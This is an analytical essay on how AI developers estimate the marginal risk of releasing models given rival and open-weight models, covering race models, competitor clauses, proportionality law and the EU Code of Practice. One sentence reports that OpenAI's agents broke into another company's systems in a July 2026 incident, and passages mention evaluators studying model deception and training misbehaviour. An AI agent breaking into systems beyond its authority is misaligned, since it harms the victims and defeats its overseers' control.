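For cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat longer lag. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven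 months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

Even for a single model, estimates of how far it trails the leading models vary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months, but similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. A later open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, but The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

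The lag also depends on how it is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses public scores to count back from an open model's release to the first day that any closed model had an equal or better score. GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind on this measure because it matches GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long closed models had already been at GLM-5.2's level, and doesn't predict when an open model will reach 60.

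If the lag stays about the same, it can still serve as a rough forecast. Return to the 1,000 misusers, and suppose the new release is the first model that helps with the task. It adds successes at a rate of 4 a year until a rival's open-weight model matches it and 700 people would have used that instead. After that it adds 1.2 a year. When the match comes after a fraction *g* of the year, the first-year total is

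*4g + 1.2(1 − g) = 1.2 + 2.8g*

With a lag of four months, the release adds about 2.1 successes in its first year, and with a lag of seven months, about 2.8. A developer that treated the future rival as already available would report 1.2, missing about 43% of the total in the first case and 57% in the second.

A new model's lead over existing open models matters only if it includes something dangerous. The open models available on release day already give attackers the abilities that the best closed models had a few months earlier. If those abilities were enough for the task, a new model that is ahead in general ability may add little. If the task became possible only with the last few months of progress, even a short lead matters a great deal. Measuring the lead in months or averaging over many abilities doesn't show which case applies.

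A rival model can catch up in capability and still be far behind in safeguards. SaferAI, which published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind the leading closed models but refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused consistently. Findings from CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, are more mixed. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and allowed requests for help with developing cyberattacks, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

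The baseline for misuse is the most capable model that will actually help an attacker, which isn't necessarily the most capable model available. If Opus 4.7 reliably refuses him, it doesn't help him, however capable it is. In mid-2026, the best model that would help him may well have been GLM-5.2. A company about to release an unprotected model stronger than GLM-5.2 can't show that its release adds little by pointing to an even stronger closed model. If a closed model's safeguards work, releasing it adds little misuse whether or not GLM-5.2 exists.

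### What outsiders can't see, and how to report a range

Nobody has a list of the 1,000 people in the example. A company with a closed model knows which accounts it has banned, but not whether their owners gave up or went to a rival. The developer of an open-weight model can't even see who its users are. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests looking at indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, publicly posted modified copies, and incident reports that companies share. These may show what kinds of misuse are happening, but they won't produce a number like 700.

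*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that there are few data for checking models of AI risk, but that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. If an average of 3.8 people a year were succeeding before the new release, a year with no successes would have only about a 2% chance of occurring, so the example's figures can't describe biological weapons. The lack of past attacks is less informative about a release that gives people abilities they didn't have before.

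Better access helps outsiders find weak reasoning but may not give them the missing facts. METR's reviewers, who saw unpublished material, say they would probably have rejected Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research based on the original report's evidence alone. They accepted the rating because of later evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a major field.

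With so much unknown, a single figure such as 1.2 is misleadingly exact. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Experts give each quantity a most likely value and a range instead of one number. A computer then draws a value for each quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. The outcome is a spread of results from which one can read statements such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars". (The paper also tries language models as substitute experts, after checking their estimates against human ones.)

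The method as published starts from a world with little or no AI. To find out what one release adds when rivals exist, an assessor would calculate expected successes with and without the release in every draw, then subtract within that draw. Suppose between 50 and 600 misusers lack the rival's model, and the uplift is between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points. Expected successes are then between 1.4 and 8.6 a year without the release and between 2 and 9 with it. Subtracting one range from the other implies that the release adds between −6.6 and 7.6 successes a year. Most of that uncertainty isn't real, because a high uplift in one world means a high uplift in the other. Subtracting within each draw gives a range from 0.05 to 4.8.

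A simplified version of the calculation fits in a table. It gives each of the two quantities three possible values, with a 50% chance of the middle value and a 25% chance of each of the others, and assumes that the quantities are independent.

| People without the rival's model | Uplift of 0.1 points (25%) | Uplift of 0.4 points (50%) | Uplift of 0.8 points (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (25%) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
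| 300 (50%) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 600 (25%) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The average is about 1.3 additional successes a year, close to the original estimate of 1.2. But there is a 38% chance that the figure is below 0.5, which most people would call a small addition, and a 31% chance that it is 2.4 or more. A developer that reported only the 1.2 would hide both possibilities. It could also publish the range for a world without rivals, which here runs from 1 to 8 with a middle value of 4, for readers who reject the baseline that includes rivals.

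The assumption that the quantities are unrelated may be wrong. The people who can't find or run a rival's open-weight model may also be the least able to carry out an attack, in which case the release helps them less than it helps the average user. An assessor who believes this should lower the uplift estimate for that group and report the adjustment.

The table also shows that better evidence on how many people already use an alternative would help. Even a perfect uplift trial that fixed the uplift at 0.4 points would leave a range from 0.2 to 2.4, because a laboratory trial can't measure existing use of alternatives.

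## How a release changes what rivals do next

The estimates so far treat rivals' models as fixed. In the two-model example, B comes out on the same day with the same safeguards whatever A's developer does. But releasing A can change when B comes out, what B can do and how strong its safeguards are. If A's developer defends the release by pointing to B, it may be citing a model that the release helped cause.

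The earlier formula for A's marginal risk, 6 − 4*p*, used a single probability that B comes out. Allowing for A's influence takes two. Let *p*₁ be the chance that B comes out if A does, and *p*₀ the chance that B comes out if A doesn't:

*marginal risk of A = (16 + 2p₁) − (10 + 6p₀) = 6 + 2p₁ − 6p₀*

Suppose B is 90% likely to follow A but only 30% likely to appear without it. A then adds 6 units of harm, the same as if it had no rival. A developer that puts the 90% into the old formula reports 2.4 units. This mistake is easy to make because everyone can see whether B comes out after A's release, but nobody can observe how likely B was to appear without A.

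A's release may also only make B come out sooner. Suppose B would have come out in two years anyway, but A's release cuts the wait to six months. Over the two years, total harm is 35 with A and 20 without it, so A adds 15. A developer that assumes B would have come out in six months regardless gets a baseline of 29 and reports 6. The developer has left out the 9 units of harm that B causes, at 6 a year, by coming out a year and a half earlier.

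A's release can also deter a rival. If B's owner would have launched in six months but gives up because A has taken the customers, A adds only 3 units over the two years.

### How one release leads to another

Even describing a model can show rivals that it is possible to build one like it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version that August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a copy and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff and others. The announcement prompted at least two attempts to replicate the model, and OpenAI's restraint probably helped prevent the release of one of them.

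Developers can also train other models on a publicly available model's answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Distillation lets a closed model contribute to an open-weight one, which may gain the closed model's abilities without its refusals. If B's developer trained B on A's answers, withholding A might have left B less capable or prevented B from being made.

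According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports both action against unauthorised distillation and limits on China's access to advanced chips.

### Two developers at 8 and a third at 2

A release can also give rivals grounds to relax their safeguards. Suppose the developers of models A and B both hold their safeguards at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each has a policy that lets it lower them to just above those of its least protective rival. While they are each other's only rivals, neither can lower its safeguards, because each must stay above 8. Then a third developer releases C, an equally capable model with safeguards at 2. Both policies now allow a drop to, say, 2.1.

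Two of the three developers were careful, but their policies allowed them to lower their safeguards to the third's level. Williams and colleagues warn that a single "defector" could trigger a rapid decline in safeguards as companies try to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They also explain why a company might keep its safeguards even if its policy allows it to drop them. Dropping them could lose it public trust, and it would struggle to convince a court that a harm was unforeseeable if it had once recognised the danger and protected against it.

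OpenAI's clause sets more conditions than the simple policy in the example, and they have different effects. One requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that the rival is as dangerous and as poorly protected as it looks. If C's safeguards appear to be at 2 only because its developer keeps some of them confidential, and are really at 6, a good check would prevent most of the fall, but if they really are at 2, the check only delays it.

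The promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps safeguards from falling below 2.1. Without it, a developer could set weaker safeguards than C's to win customers who dislike refusals, and C's developer could respond by weakening its own further. But the limit still depends on C's safeguards. If they drop to 1, other developers may lower theirs to 1.1.

Public acknowledgement doesn't change the numbers, but it gives customers and regulators a chance to object. It could also speed up the next drop in safeguards. B's developer may have been unsure how weak C's safeguards were, and would learn from an announcement by A's developer that somebody had checked.

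Only the condition about overall risk can prevent the fall in safeguards altogether. Suppose the three models have equal numbers of users, and the yearly harm from accidents with each model is 10 units minus its safeguard score. Total harm is 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. If A's developer lowers its score from 8 to 2.1, the total rises to 17.9, an increase OpenAI could hardly call negligible. The condition is weaker for deliberate misuse, because attackers who know about C can already use it, so weakening A's safeguards adds less harm.

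Even the accident figure depends on what B's developer does next. A's developer calculates an increase of 5.9 by assuming that B stays at 8. If A's announcement persuades B's developer to follow, the decision adds 11.8.

If C's owner then withdraws it, whether A and B return to 8 depends on a small difference in the wording of their developers' policies. If each policy only requires safeguards at least as good as the rival's, both can stay at 2.1, because each developer can cite the other's safeguards. OpenAI's clause requires *more* protection than the rival's. Two developers can't both meet that requirement, so if they kept checking, they would have to keep overtaking each other until they were back at 8.

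Matching the average of its rivals would only slow the fall. A's developer would drop to 5, halfway between B at 8 and C at 2. B's developer would then drop to 3.5, A's to 2.75, and so on towards 2. A minimum that a developer keeps whatever its rivals do prevents this.

Anthropic's commitments about competitors can raise safeguards instead. Suppose B's developer raises B's safeguards from 8 to 9 with a technique that others can easily copy. Under a rule like Anthropic's, A's developer would try to reach 9 too, even with C at 2, because one competitor with better safeguards is enough to trigger the rule.

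Anthropic's stronger commitment is to delay until it matches its competitors. This applies only when all competitors with highly capable models can make a convincing case for safety, so a single careless release like C keeps it from applying.

Anthropic says such commitments may help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom, to the extent that other developers invest in showing clearly that they prioritise safety. That condition is a limitation, because good safeguards are often harder to see than bad ones. Users soon find out which model refuses least, but if B's developer keeps its improvement secret, A's developer won't know to match it.

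### Models of a race

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe for everybody.

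A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s = μ ÷ (n × e)*

or 1 if that is smaller. More teams or more enmity means less safety. If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ ÷ *e* before the second team prefers to overtake.

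Working these formulas through with μ = 1 gives the following chances of catastrophe.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, and so does knowing how close the race is. Rivals learn from a release that another competitor is in the race, and everyone can use its test scores to see how far ahead or behind they are.

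The model describes one race with one winner, but AI companies release products every few months. It also assumes that safety never helps a team win, whereas customers sometimes prefer a safer product. It is better at explaining why a leader with a small advantage might cut corners than at predicting how much a particular company will.

Qi (2026) models how two competing firms time their AI releases in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an unreviewed preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete". Each firm's system gets better and safer with time, but at a slowing rate. The first firm to release takes a larger share of the market, and both firms value future profits less than present ones.

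In the preprint's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no rival would wait until time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when its model reaches about 91% of the best possible quality. Competition from one rival moves the first release up to 0.38, when quality is about 32%. The best release time for society, counting the harm from unfinished models, is 2.64. If there are three firms, and the first to release still takes 70% while the others split the rest, the same formula gives a first release at about 0.17.

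The payoffs in Qi's model don't support the conclusion that both firms release at 0.38. A firm that releases at the same time as its rival gets half the market with a poor product and earns about 0.15 in the model's units of profit. If it waits until 2.40, it gets only 30% of the market, but with a much better product, and earns about 0.21. So the first firm is still under pressure to release early, but its rival does better by waiting than by releasing at the same time.

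Some of the preprint's other results are useful warnings. Promises to wait change the release date only if rivals can see a breach and respond to it. A slower firm may publish its model openly to weaken the leader's hold on the market, which makes the leader hurry. A compulsory waiting period can backfire if firms have to stop improving a model when the wait begins. With a wait of 0.2, they would freeze their models at time 0.18 instead of 0.38, at about half the quality. If they could keep improving them during the wait, the delay would help.

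### Experiments on the excuse

These models assume that decision-makers respond to incentives and feel no reluctance. Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else would do the same thing anyway.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir let participants choose whether to take a selfish action. Some could prevent the action by refusing, while others could be replaced by another participant willing to take it. Participants were more inclined to act selfishly if they could be replaced, but they didn't use the excuse that someone else would do it when a social norm clearly marked the action as immoral.

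Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied a related excuse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants could accept money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save it. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if at least one member accepted, eight mice died. A significantly larger share of participants accepted in groups than alone. A main reason was their beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome. The effect also appeared in a second experiment about charity, and grew when participants repeated the task.

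The group setting also changed the stakes of each choice, so the result can't be read simply as a moral failure. Suppose 40% of people would accept the money if they were alone. In a group of eight, one person's refusal saves the eight mice only if the other seven also refuse. The chance of that is 0.6⁷, or about 2.8%, so a refusal saves an expected 0.22 mice instead of 1. Someone who cared only about the number of dead mice would therefore also find it easier to accept. Even if nobody's behaviour changed, the chance that all eight refuse would be under 2%, so almost all the mice would die, whereas 60% would live in the individual version.

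Bartling and Özdemir's result probably matters more for AI companies. It suggests that the excuse has most influence where people haven't agreed that an action is wrong, and the rules about releasing capable models are still unsettled. A published policy that permits a company to match a careless rival may make it harder for a norm against doing so to form. However, this inference is based on anonymous participants playing for modest sums, while company directors face investors, lawyers and journalists.

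### Matching downwards

The clearest example of a release hurrying a rival is from December 2025. Qi recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" soon after Google released a version of Gemini that overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI gave that release as its reason for moving resources from planned products to speed up its response. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI weakened any safeguard.

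Release dates alone are much weaker evidence of how rivals respond. xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading model within about two weeks in November 2025, which Qi treats as a striking confirmation of the theory. Large models take months to train, so all four must have been nearly finished before the first came out. A rival's announcement might have moved a launch by days or weeks, but the cluster could equally be a coincidence.

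The spread of competitor clauses is similarly ambiguous. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks with some comparison to other models in February 2025, four months after Anthropic adopted its broader clause. They may have copied the idea, but a promise companies made at a Seoul summit the previous May, to publish frameworks in time for a Paris summit that February, explains the shared date.

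Stronger evidence comes from February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals went on advancing. Competition plainly influenced the policy, but Anthropic also said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do and not to a particular careless release. In the 8-and-2 example, this is like rewriting the policy before C comes out.

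### Matching upwards in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down. He announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, whatever other companies did. Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reports.

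That pledge is the best evidence so far of one leading developer prompting another to raise its standards. Within hours, Altman referred to the proposal and promised to match it. His agreement that the industry should slow down is weaker evidence, because he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

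Anthropic began giving METR this access a month later, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data.

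OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave them narrower terms:

- METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed.
- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would work inside the company for four months, with what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".
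- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors can't see the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. However, Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding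 is unfavourable.

It is also unclear how much of the November programme was a response to Anthropic. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in late September in which leading AI companies promised independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes other pressure, including a lawsuit from California over the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Any of these might have been enough to produce some kind of outside assessment, so the outcome may have been overdetermined.

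Testimony from Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that Altman's pledge did matter inside the company. Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and he asked colleagues why they were having this discussion when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The pledge gave him an argument that nobody could answer well, but the programme that followed still fell short of what Altman had promised.

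OpenAI's pause in August isn't evidence of matching. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. It said it did this because its own standards had to stay ahead of the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. Amodei's essay can't have caused the pause because it came out after OpenAI's statement.

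If anything, the influence ran from OpenAI to Anthropic. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons his position had hardened. An accident at one company seems to have contributed to a stricter commitment at another, which one would not have predicted from either the race models or the competitor clauses.

### If rivals would have done the same anyway

A developer may reply that its own choices don't affect what its rivals release or when. This must sometimes be true. A rival with government backing and little contact with American companies may not care whether one of those companies holds back a release. Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

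A developer often has only partial influence over a rival's response, but even a small influence can reverse its own decision. In the earlier example where safeguards cost money, harm and losses total 18 units a year if neither developer uses safeguards, 18.5 if one does and 16 if both do. Suppose B's developer has a 10% chance of adding safeguards whatever A's developer does. The expected total is then 18.25 if A's developer adds them and 18.05 if it doesn't, so A's developer should not add them. If its example would raise B's chance from 10% to 20%, the expected total with A's safeguards falls to 18.0, slightly better than the 18.05 without them.

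Nobody has measured that ten-point difference for any real pair of companies. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field adopts them. This may well be right, but a rival could say the same while waiting for Google DeepMind to go first. Each company would then look as if the other's restraint made no difference to it, even though either might adopt the safeguards if the other did so first.

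Better evidence would need to separate a rival's reaction to a release from the effects of a cause common to both developers. Outside testers could measure how often rivals' models refuse dangerous requests before and after one developer changes a safeguard. Suppose the developer of model A loosens its filters for hacking but not for biology. Over the next three months, the refusal rate of a rival's model, B, falls by 20 percentage points on hacking and by 5 on biology. The extra 15 points would be a rough estimate of A's influence on B, unless something else affected only hacking refusals.

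Measuring how a release affects a rival's release date requires a record of what the rival had planned. Evaluators with employee-like access could note a company's schedule and intended safeguards at regular intervals, and compare them with what the company did after a competitor's surprise release. Delays with unrelated causes, such as a power failure at a data centre, would help to show whether rivals slow down when a competitor does. If model A slips by two months for such a reason and the developer of rival model B then takes longer over its own safety tests, A's timing probably mattered. If B's schedule and safeguards stay the same through several such delays and surprise releases, A's developer has good grounds for treating B as fixed in the baseline.

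## Whether safeguards and restrictions are proportionate

Even if model B will stay on the market whatever A's developer does, a government can still order A's developer to add filters or to withdraw A. Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places would ask whether such an order is proportionate. The wording varies, but the test usually has four steps:

1. The government has a legitimate aim, such as preventing attacks.
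2. The measure helps to achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would achieve it equally well.
4. The costs of the measure are not excessive for what it gains.

The baseline makes no difference at the first step, because preventing attacks is a legitimate aim regardless of who else sells models. It matters at the other three steps, because each depends on what would happen without the measure.

Withdrawing A while B remains lowers yearly harm from 18 to 16, so it narrowly passes the second step. If every attacker could use B just as well, harm would be 16 with or without A, so an order to withdraw only A would achieve nothing and would fail this step. An order to withdraw both models would pass, because it would lower harm from 16 to 10.

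Courts have struck down restrictions that covered only some sources of a risk. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the British government had shut an Iranian bank out of the UK's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the UK Supreme Court found the order disproportionate, because the risk came with Iranian banking in general and ministers couldn't justify singling out one bank. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered an Austrian rule that required new dental clinics to show that patients needed them but exempted group practices offering the same treatment. The court held that a restriction is suitable only if it pursues its aim consistently and systematically. A regulator may still start with one AI company, but needs a reason for choosing it, such as evidence that its model is more dangerous than the rest.

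At the third step, A's developer might propose filters as a milder measure than withdrawal. If the filters remove three quarters of the harm A adds, they prevent 1.5 of the 2 units, so they are not quite as effective. Filters on both models would prevent 6 units, but they would also burden B's developer, and courts are usually reluctant to call a measure milder when it moves the burden to somebody else.

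The fourth step needs a figure for benefits. Suppose that either model alone brings its users benefits worth 9 units a year, and that adding the other brings 3 more, for a total of 12. Each developer's filters again impose a burden of 2 units on society.

| Order | Harm prevented | Benefits lost or costs imposed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw A, leave B unprotected | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Filter A, leave B unprotected | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
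| Withdraw both | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Filter both | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Only the order to filter both models is proportionate. Withdrawing both would prevent the most harm, but the lost benefits would outweigh the harm prevented. Showing that a rule must cover everyone is therefore not enough to justify a ban.

### The parallel with war

Philosophers who write about self-defence and war also use the term "proportionality" and have their own dispute about baselines. Jeff McMahan, replying to critics of his views on Israel's war in Gaza, argued that judging whether a war is proportionate requires speculating about what would happen if it were not fought. His critics were also speculating when they predicted that his suggested alternatives would probably fail.

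Suppose a bombing raid will kill 50 civilians. If it stops a militia from killing 500 other people, preventing those deaths counts in favour of the raid. Now suppose instead that the militia would kill the same 50 civilians within the hour by shelling the same street. If we simply compare outcomes with and without the raid, it does almost no harm, and a small military advantage would justify it. A's developer is in this second position with respect to attackers who could use either A or B.

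One response in the literature on war is to moralise the baseline, which means a country can't compare its war with something seriously wrong that it would otherwise have done itself. Without this rule, a government could make a brutal war look proportionate by planning a worse one.

Other people's wrongs have to stay in the baseline when assessing what an act prevents, so the condition cannot extend to everybody's wrongdoing. If the baseline left out the 500 killings that the militia planned, preventing them would count as no benefit, and no war of rescue could ever be proportionate. Similarly, a developer that wants credit for drawing users away from a more dangerous rival has to include that rival in the baseline, and someone who leaves the rival out when counting A's harm has to leave out that credit too.

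An army's actions can also lead others to do harm, as when an occupation provokes terrorism. McMahan has defended counting such harm in full. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, gives it less weight because it depends on another person's choice. Misuse of an AI model also depends on an attacker's choice, so a developer might ask for the same discount, though it wouldn't apply to accidents. At half weight, A's harm falls from 6 to 3 if A is alone and from 2 to 1 if B exists. Its benefits are then three times its harm on either baseline, so the discount makes the release look better without settling which baseline to use.

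A stricter standard applies to harming people who have done nothing to forfeit their right not to be harmed, which McMahan's *Proportionality and Time* calls wide proportionality. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who may be liable to it, such as an aggressor's soldiers. Harming innocent people as the lesser evil is justified only if it is necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to others. The victims of an AI-assisted attack are innocent, so benefits only one and a half times the harm might not be enough. McMahan (2014) also sets out the traditional view that only certain kinds of good can justify killing in war. On that view, an economic boom can't offset civilian deaths, and by analogy, faster office work couldn't offset deaths from a bioweapon.

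This standard is probably too strict for most AI releases. Governments let people build roads and sell medicines that will kill somebody, and they count convenience among the benefits. A release that spreads a small risk over many people, most of whom also gain from AI, is more like a road than a bombing raid. The comparison with war fits better when a developer has strong evidence that its model will help a particular kind of attacker kill people who gain little from the model.

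### Benefits need the same baseline as harms

A hypothetical model A brings a benefit of 9 and a harm of 6 if it is alone, or a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2 if model B already exists. The benefit is 1.5 times the harm in both cases. But if the developer counts everything users do with A as a benefit and subtracts from the harm whatever B would have caused anyway, it compares a benefit of 9 with a harm of 2, a ratio of 4.5.

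| Benefit counted | Harm counted | Benefit ÷ harm | Benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (A alone) | 6 (A alone) | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 (B exists) | 2 (B exists) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 (A alone) | 2 (B exists) | 4.5 | 7 |
| 3 (B exists) | 6 (A alone) | 0.5 | −3 |

The last row shows the same mistake in the other direction. A critic could make it by discounting A's benefits because other chatbots offer them, while blaming A for every attack it assisted. Any determination that benefits outweigh risks, including the one in Anthropic's first Risk Report, needs to be checked for both mistakes.

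The ratio of benefit to harm can change even when both are measured against the same baseline. If B serves nearly all of A's users equally well, A might add a benefit of only 1 and a harm of 2, so releasing it would do more harm than good even though A would have been worth having without B. If A works well in languages that B handles badly, its added benefit might be 7. Both results are legitimate because the benefit and the harm come from the same comparison.

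The burden of safeguards should also be measured counterfactually. In the table of four orders, filtering A has a burden of 2 units even though B is available. Suppose half of that is money and the other half is the loss to people whose harmless requests A refuses. If asking B instead removes two thirds of their loss, the total burden falls to about 1.3 units. Filtering A alone prevents 1.5 units of harm, so it now passes, with the benefit slightly exceeding the burden. Developers often point out that a rival's unprotected model makes their own filters less useful, but it also reduces the loss those filters impose on people with harmless requests.

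### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and adopts the principle that risk management should be proportionate to the risk. The chapter uses different comparisons for theft and for the other dangers a model poses.

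Under the Code's security commitment, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, including a rival's. This exemption makes sense at the second step of the test because a thief could download something better. A company must still protect a model that only equals the best open one, which is useful because two models with equal scores can differ in ways the evaluations miss. The wording is less clear about a model that is worse overall but better at, say, virology, and a cautious company would keep protecting it.

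The Code lets a company do less work on a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". For example, the company doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

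Few companies know that much about a competitor's closed model, so most reference models will be a company's own. A careless rival's model would fail the conditions anyway, just as the French transport rule bars comparison with an unsatisfactory tramway. The conditions don't fully answer Williams and colleagues' doubt about whether a company may cite rivals when it decides that a safety risk is acceptable, but they do stop a company from using a dangerous model as its reference.

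### Scaling duties by distance from the frontier

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai proposed a more explicit scale for open-weight models in 2026. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer's duties depend on how its model compares with the best closed models:

- A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
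- A model that equals them needs standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and its users.

This approach judges proportionality against a baseline that includes rival models, and it spares small developers from expensive tests of models that add little risk. However, an open model that only matches well-protected closed models in capability still falls in the middle group, even though it could add a lot of misuse.

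The scale also shifts as the best closed models improve. Suppose "well below" means ten points behind the best closed model on some index, and the top closed score rises 15 points a year. A capability that needed the most intensive evaluation when it was new would need only the lightest eight months later, even if it were no less dangerous.

Concordia AI and Z.ai partly guard against this with "red lines", which are outcomes they treat as unacceptable regardless of what competitors offer. If a model crosses one, its developer suspends or postpones the release. They also want the thresholds for dangerous capabilities set lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. The thresholds may change with society's defences, since a better-defended society can tolerate more dangerous capabilities. However, a simplified evaluation is more likely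 to miss a crossed red line. It would be safer if developers further behind the frontier had less paperwork but still ran the same tests for the worst dangers.

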